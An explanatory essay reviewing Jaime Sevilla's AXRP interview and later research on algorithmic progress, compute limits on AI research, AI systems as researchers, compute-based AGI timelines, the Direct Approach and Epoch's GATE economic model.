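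They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 1.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
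| Chinchilla's balance of text and parameters | 3.7x |
| Everything else | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The total corresponds to 2.1x a year, and most of it comes from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Using a regression, Ho and colleagues had estimated that the transformer gave a saving of only 6.6x at a similar amount of compute, and they attributed most of the remaining progress to the passing of time.

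Gundlach and colleagues find a 6.5x gap between their total and the earlier 22,000x from Ho and colleagues, but the 22,000x covers nine years. Over eleven years, 2.8x a year would come to more than 90,000x, so the real gap is about 28x.

The figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is also uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the figure assumes that the trend holds over another five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total. The paper's abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives a total of 6,930x, or 2.2x a year.

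Given these results, something like 2x to 3x a year is still a fair description of what the largest developers gained up to 2023, but much of that measured progress would have stopped if their compute had stopped growing. A developer whose compute grows every year keeps getting more out of the transformer, and a regression on dates counts this as new progress. The measured rate also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that activate only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2x relative to ordinary transformers.

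*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual model is wrong but suggests another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they knew budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for and found different methods.

The regression also treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods, when some have better ones and may choose their compute accordingly. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result. If developers with better methods tend to use less compute, the estimate is too high. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill's summary of the note, reports that the error reached a factor of four in either direction in a simulation, and that a speculative comparison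 with experiments suggested Epoch's figure might be nine times too high.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, much less than the 44 that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text. They also note that many design changes save little compute but keep very large training runs from breaking down.

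Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has instead raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This estimate covers all of training, including the reasoning methods that the 2024 study left out. Ho grants that the number looks odd, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and 10x a year implies a nearly millionfold gain in efficiency between two fairly similar designs.

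Ho thinks much of the difference comes from data, including text written by larger models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Such reductions are partly an accounting effect, because the small model's figure leaves out the compute used to train the large one. They also do little to help a developer trying to build the most capable model, who has no larger model to imitate.

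### Does research need compute as much as ideas?

Compute may also determine how quickly researchers find better methods. Sevilla believed it played a large part, though his evidence was informal. People at AI companies had told him that their employers limited hiring because new researchers would need compute that existing staff were already using. Researchers learn by running experiments, and the most important question about a new method is often whether it still works at a large scale, which takes a lot of compute to test.

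Whether research is limited by ideas or by compute affects how much progress would speed up once AI can do it. If ideas are scarce, a company could run thousands of AI researchers and improve its methods very quickly, but if compute is scarce, those researchers would have to share the same chips. Sevilla expected progress to speed up substantially even with scarce compute, but much less than the number of researchers would suggest.

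Some historical evidence supports him. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI and described many ideas that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones. Scale dependence adds a second constraint, since even a company that has found the right method may need a very large training run to benefit from it.

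The opposing case is that AI researchers could get around these limits by finding methods that save a lot of compute at any size, or by recognising from small tests which methods will scale. Improving data may be even easier. Patel and Han relay a point from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could improve datasets by training on different ones and comparing the results.

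Economists' models of research reduce the dispute to one number, r. Each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve AI software could make progress accelerate without any more chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, but many assume that methods improve 3x a year. Assuming 10x for the same research effort would roughly double those estimates. The estimates also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research, which makes them too high. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of progress in a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that scale dependence can support either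 side, depending on the rest of the model.

### AI systems as researchers

Sevilla said AI could help laboratories make better use of limited compute by predicting the results of AI experiments. A laboratory that can test only ten ideas gains a lot from knowing which ones are likely to work. A colleague of his at Epoch had considered a benchmark for this kind of prediction.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the value of such judgement directly. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI programmer, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each became the standard. A model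 that matches the final result of that attempt after 20 hours scores 2x.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15x to 4.37x, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. If that result carried over to a whole laboratory, it would be worth about seven months of compute growth at 4x a year. The best models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025.

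That condition is far from certain. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and nobody can test on a single chip whether a method works at scale. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports a test closer to the original idea, with less encouraging results. Six leading models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, forecast whether each would succeed and ranked them. A separate program then tried to run them all. The forecasts were better than assuming the average success rate, but there was no clear evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was a better choice than the one it wrote down first.

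AI companies have begun to report on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures show how much work AI can take over, not how much faster the models improve.

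In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in the pace of improvement, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

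This fits Sevilla's view that compute limits research, but it is a weak test of that view because human labour may have been the constraint. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, now Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here covers any AI help with designing, training and debugging new models. Such help could matter to Google's progress without making it faster than before, particularly if each improvement takes more work than the last.

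## When does Sevilla expect AI to match people, and should it come sooner or later?

In the interview, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can take over scientific and technological progress from humans. Filan asked whether AGI was five years away or fifty. Sevilla did not name a year but described how much training compute AGI might need and how fast compute might grow, so a listener has to combine the two to get a date.

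### How much compute AGI might need

Sevilla thought 1e26 FLOP was too little compute to train an AI that could work as a colleague. Developers had nearly reached that scale by mid-2024, and he did not think such an AI was imminent.

Sevilla thought 1e40 FLOP was more than AI would need to match people. That number goes back to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much computation animals' nervous systems had performed over evolution. Her central figure was nearer 1e41, and Sevilla said that rerunning evolution might take 1e42 or 1e43 if humans were a lucky result. He expected current methods to need less compute than evolution. Cotra's estimate leaves out most of the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment, so it is not a strict upper limit. But modern training corrects a model after every batch of text, while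 evolution gets feedback only when an animal survives or dies, so it is reasonable to guess that training would need much less compute.

Sevilla had little to guide him between those two numbers. He said his distribution was perhaps "pretty uniform between 10^26 and 10^36 or so", which gives each of the ten orders of magnitude a 10% chance of containing the amount of compute required. He warned against taking such numbers very seriously. He said nobody had a good answer to what a model trained with 10^28 FLOP would be able to do. His colleague David Owen had reviewed attempts to predict which tasks AI would automate, and found that they all disagreed.

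### The Direct Approach

Filan brought up another estimate, from Epoch itself. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the idea behind the Turing test, that if a skilled judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. The paper's method, the Direct Approach, converts a model's error into how much text a judge must read to tell the two apart.

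It uses the Chinchilla scaling law. Suppose that E, the error that no amount of scaling removes, is the true unpredictability of human writing. The rest of the error then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token differ from those of human text. A judge who knew both sets of probabilities would gain a little evidence from each token, on average equal to this excess error. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a "slowdown", the number of times more text a person needs than the ideal judge. For a judge who starts at even odds and stops when 90% sure, their formula is approximately:

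tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × slowdown ÷ (error − E)

The ideal judge needs about 112 tokens when the excess error is 0.0157. A person with a slowdown of 50 needs 5,600, about the length of a scientific paper.

With the constants Epoch AI published for the method, the scaling law then gives about 1e31 FLOP as the compute needed to reach that error. If the slowdown is only 10, the excess error has to be five times smaller, and the compute rises to about 5e35 FLOP. These results are close to the range Filan quoted for AI as smart as people, 1e30 to 3e35 FLOP.

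The range is so wide because error falls very slowly as compute grows. With the same constants, passing as human over a text ten times as long takes about three million times the compute, so a modest mistake about the judge changes the FLOP estimate enormously. Epoch had no measurements of the slowdown, so it polled its own staff, whose median estimate was 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring it with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure who wrote it.

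Sevilla told Filan to treat the result as an upper bound, because writing something useful is much easier than imitating a particular kind of writer perfectly. A program can, for example, play Go superbly in a style no human would use. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) makes the same point and adds that the bound applies only if the scaling laws continue to hold. Sevilla also called this a big "if", since they would have to hold for ten more orders of magnitude. Another weakness of the bound is that a judge who sees only the finished paper cannot tell whether the experiment in it took place, so a model could pass the test without being able to do the research.

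### From compute to a date

Sevilla expected compute to grow roughly 4x a year until about the end of the decade, when the largest training run would use around 1e29 FLOP. Growth would then have to slow. If AI had not yet sped up the economy, spending on it could eventually grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. He guessed that compute might still rise by ten orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2050, though he added that beyond 1e36 FLOP a year the heat might melt the Earth. That may be an exaggeration, but at the efficiency of an H100 cluster, 1e36 FLOP a year would take about 5e16 watts, nearly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

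He did not turn this into a probability, so the following calculation is only an illustration. If training compute starts at Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP at the beginning of 2024 and grows 4x a year for six years, it reaches 2e29 FLOP. That is 3.3 orders of magnitude above 1e26, so spreading the probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude gives a 33% chance of AGI by 2030.

But if Sevilla's range describes the compute AGI would take with 2024 methods, it should be compared with effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress. At the 3x a year he gave for algorithms, six years of progress would multiply 2e29 by 729, to about 1.5e32, and raise the chance to 62%.

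Sevilla never said which he meant. The ends of his range suggest fixed methods, since he judged 1e26 by the models of the time and the Direct Approach relies on a 2022 scaling law. When he turned to dates, however, he talked only about raw compute. This unstated choice nearly doubles the answer, and the shape of the spread matters too:

| Belief about the requirement | Chance by 2030, compute alone | Chance by 2030, with algorithms at 3x a year |
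|---|---|---|
| Even from 1e26 to 1e36 | 33% | 62% |
| Even from 1e26 to 1e40 | 24% | 44% |
| Bell curve around 1e31, standard deviation of two orders of magnitude | 20% | 72% |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. With the even spread up to 1e36, progress of 2x a year gives 51%, and Ho's recent guess of 10x a year gives 93%. Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP and was not AGI, but taking that into account lowers the first row only slightly, to 28% and 55%.

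In 2023 Epoch AI used the Direct Approach to build its own model of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. The model counted effective compute, and Epoch lowered the requirement from 1e32 to 1e30 FLOP because the higher figure was an upper bound. The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median year of 2029, but also a 10% chance of a date after 2084. The closeness of the 57% to the 62% above is weak confirmation, because both figures rest on guesses about the requirement and extrapolate the same trends. Epoch said the model did not represent its authors' overall views.

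### Does the range imply a missing idea?

Filan noticed that most of Sevilla's range lies above 5e28 FLOP, the largest training run that public text would support. He argued that developers need at least one big idea if they run out of text before they reach AGI. Sevilla agreed to some extent but doubted that the idea had to be big. He said it might be "use synthetic data", and that this might simply work.

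On the even spread, 73% of the range lies beyond 5e28. The amount of usable text is uncertain, but even with Epoch's highest estimate, 56% of the range is out of reach. Filan's point therefore holds if the range refers to raw compute. If it refers to the compute needed with 2024 methods, better methods would make a run of 5e28 at the end of 2028 equivalent to about 1.2e31, and only half the range would lie beyond it. Those better methods also depend on new ideas, though. Filan's argument shows that a developer probably can't get to AGI just by enlarging a 2024 model and training it on more of the web. It gives little indication of how long the missing ideas will take, and developers had begun training on problems with checkable answers by the time the interview came out.

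### The 2025 forecast

Sevilla gave dates a year later, in an episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* recorded on 4 September 2025. He and Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, discussed what they expected up to 2040. Sevilla's answer for when AI will do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a human was 2034. Edelman's usual answer was 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050.

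Sevilla's 2034 date is his mode, the year he thought AGI was most likely to arrive. His median is the date by which he thought the chance would reach 50%. He put it perhaps a decade later, because he could see more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

Sevilla called his reasoning very crude. He expected the largest training run to use about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, a thousand times more than in 2025, and to produce a very impressive model. Some cognitive tasks would still be hard to automate, such as fine motor control and keeping track of a strategic situation. Automating those might take a hundred times more compute, or 1e31 FLOP, which he thought developers could reach by 2034. The 1e31 figure is exactly the middle of the range he had given Filan.

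A hundredfold increase in four years requires growth of about 3x a year, which is hardly a slowdown. Edelman's own rule of thumb implies a longer timeline, with the next tenfold expansion of infrastructure taking one year, the one after that two, and so on. Taken literally, the thousandfold increase would be complete in 2031 and the further hundredfold in 2040. She called the numbers very approximate, but they fit Sevilla's median better than his mode.

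Sevilla and Edelman thought the economy could be growing 10% a year by 2035. Sevilla expected a shortage of robots to hold growth back after that, since only about 30% of the work Americans do can be done remotely. Edelman was less sure, because very large numbers of AI researchers might make robots much cheaper. In their most likely scenario, AI and robots could replace nearly all human labour by about 2040. Both assumed that compute limits algorithmic progress. Edelman said that if this is wrong, automating AI research could lead to superintelligence almost at once.

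Sevilla also made what he called a bold prediction, that by the end of the decade AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with people pointing it in the right direction. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but added "maybe not that specific one". Edelman, who said she was not a mathematician, would not have been surprised if AI solved it within five years. A proof found with AI came in November 2026, after only 14 months.

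That was a clear success for the forecast, and progress in mathematics was faster than either of them had assumed. It is weaker evidence about all cognitive tasks, because Edelman had expected AI to match people early in mathematics, where results are easy to check and the work needs little contact with the outside world. In the same month as the proof, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

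Other forecasters had moved towards earlier dates by then. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. That is a much narrower achievement than the one Sevilla and Edelman were predicting, so the forecasts do not necessarily conflict.

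### GATE and the money for compute

How quickly compute grows after 2030 depends on how much AI earns and how much of that goes back into chips. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch was building an economic model to connect these factors, which would take at least another six months. Epoch AI's *GATE* came out in March 2025.

GATE simulates a loop in which investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms. Some of the compute trains AI, and larger training runs allow AI to do more of the economy's tasks. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. The economy grows, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest, aiming to make households as well off as possible over their lifetimes.

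In most runs of GATE, the world has enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. This is not independent evidence that compute is enough, because GATE assumes that sufficient compute and innovation will eventually automate any task. It also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task. The more useful result is that economic growth could speed up long before full automation. With the default settings, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks.

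Under the default settings, the world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output and roughly a hundred times actual spending that year. The world economy then grows 23% in 2027. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, singled out this figure as the model's headline claim. Potlogea and Ho (2025) themselves call that growth extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The figures are so high because the model's planner has foresight. Employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, and a planner who knows that AI will be able to do the work has good reason to spend enormous sums at once.

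GATE has optional settings that make investment more cautious. In one, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. In another, there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together they reduce the first year's investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap, and took the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

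Edelman disagreed most with GATE's assumption about investment. She thinks investors put in some multiple of what AI earns now, perhaps ten times, rather than working backwards from the value of full automation. On that basis, $100 billion of revenue might attract $1 trillion. Her account explains why spending has risen in steps, and it seems more useful than GATE's for predicting dates. GATE's investment figure was the one prediction that anyone could check immediately, and it was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. That error also weakens the case for reading GATE as advice to invest more.

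### Does Epoch speed up AI?

AXRP is a podcast about existential risk from AI, and Filan asked whether its listeners should worry that Epoch's research would help companies build AI faster. Sevilla said that to some extent it would, because understanding AI better helps people build it. But he thought companies already knew much of what Epoch published, and that the benefit of a better-informed public might outweigh the speedup.

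A few minutes later Filan suggested that Epoch might understand AI trends better than the companies do, just as skilled amateur forecasters can rival intelligence analysts who have access to secrets. Sevilla partly agreed, saying that companies look at the trees while Epoch looks at the forest. This answer is in tension with his earlier one, because if Epoch sees things that companies miss, its findings are more useful to the companies as well as to the public.

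Sevilla was also unsure whether faster progress would be bad. Slower progress would give people more time to think, but faster progress, at least for a while, might produce AI good enough to help make later systems safe. He said he changed his mind from day to day and was "just very confused". He was more comfortable about the next few years, because governments seemed to be doing mostly sensible things, but he found loss of control over AI much harder to think about.

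The question became more concrete in 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch and co-author of the Direct Approach, left with three other employees to start Mechanize. The company creates data for training AI to automate people's work. That June, Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch is "not a company incubator" and that its staff hold very different beliefs about AI. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

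Sevilla's statement rests on the belief that people who know more about AI will, on average, make better decisions. Critics replied that the founders of Mechanize knew far more than most people and had still made a terrible decision. These critics assume that automating work quickly is a mistake, which the founders would dispute. But they do identify a gap in the argument for Epoch. After working with the same data and colleagues, one co-founder went on to work on safety and another on automation, so better information may not bring people closer to agreeing on what to do.

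Epoch is officially neutral on whether advancing AI is good for society. It will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose is public understanding. That policy describes Epoch's intentions, but Filan had asked about effects. The hardest case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, and Epoch at first disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked. Sevilla called this a mistake. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer all AI companies equal access, which would be fairer to OpenAI's competitors but could help more companies improve their models.
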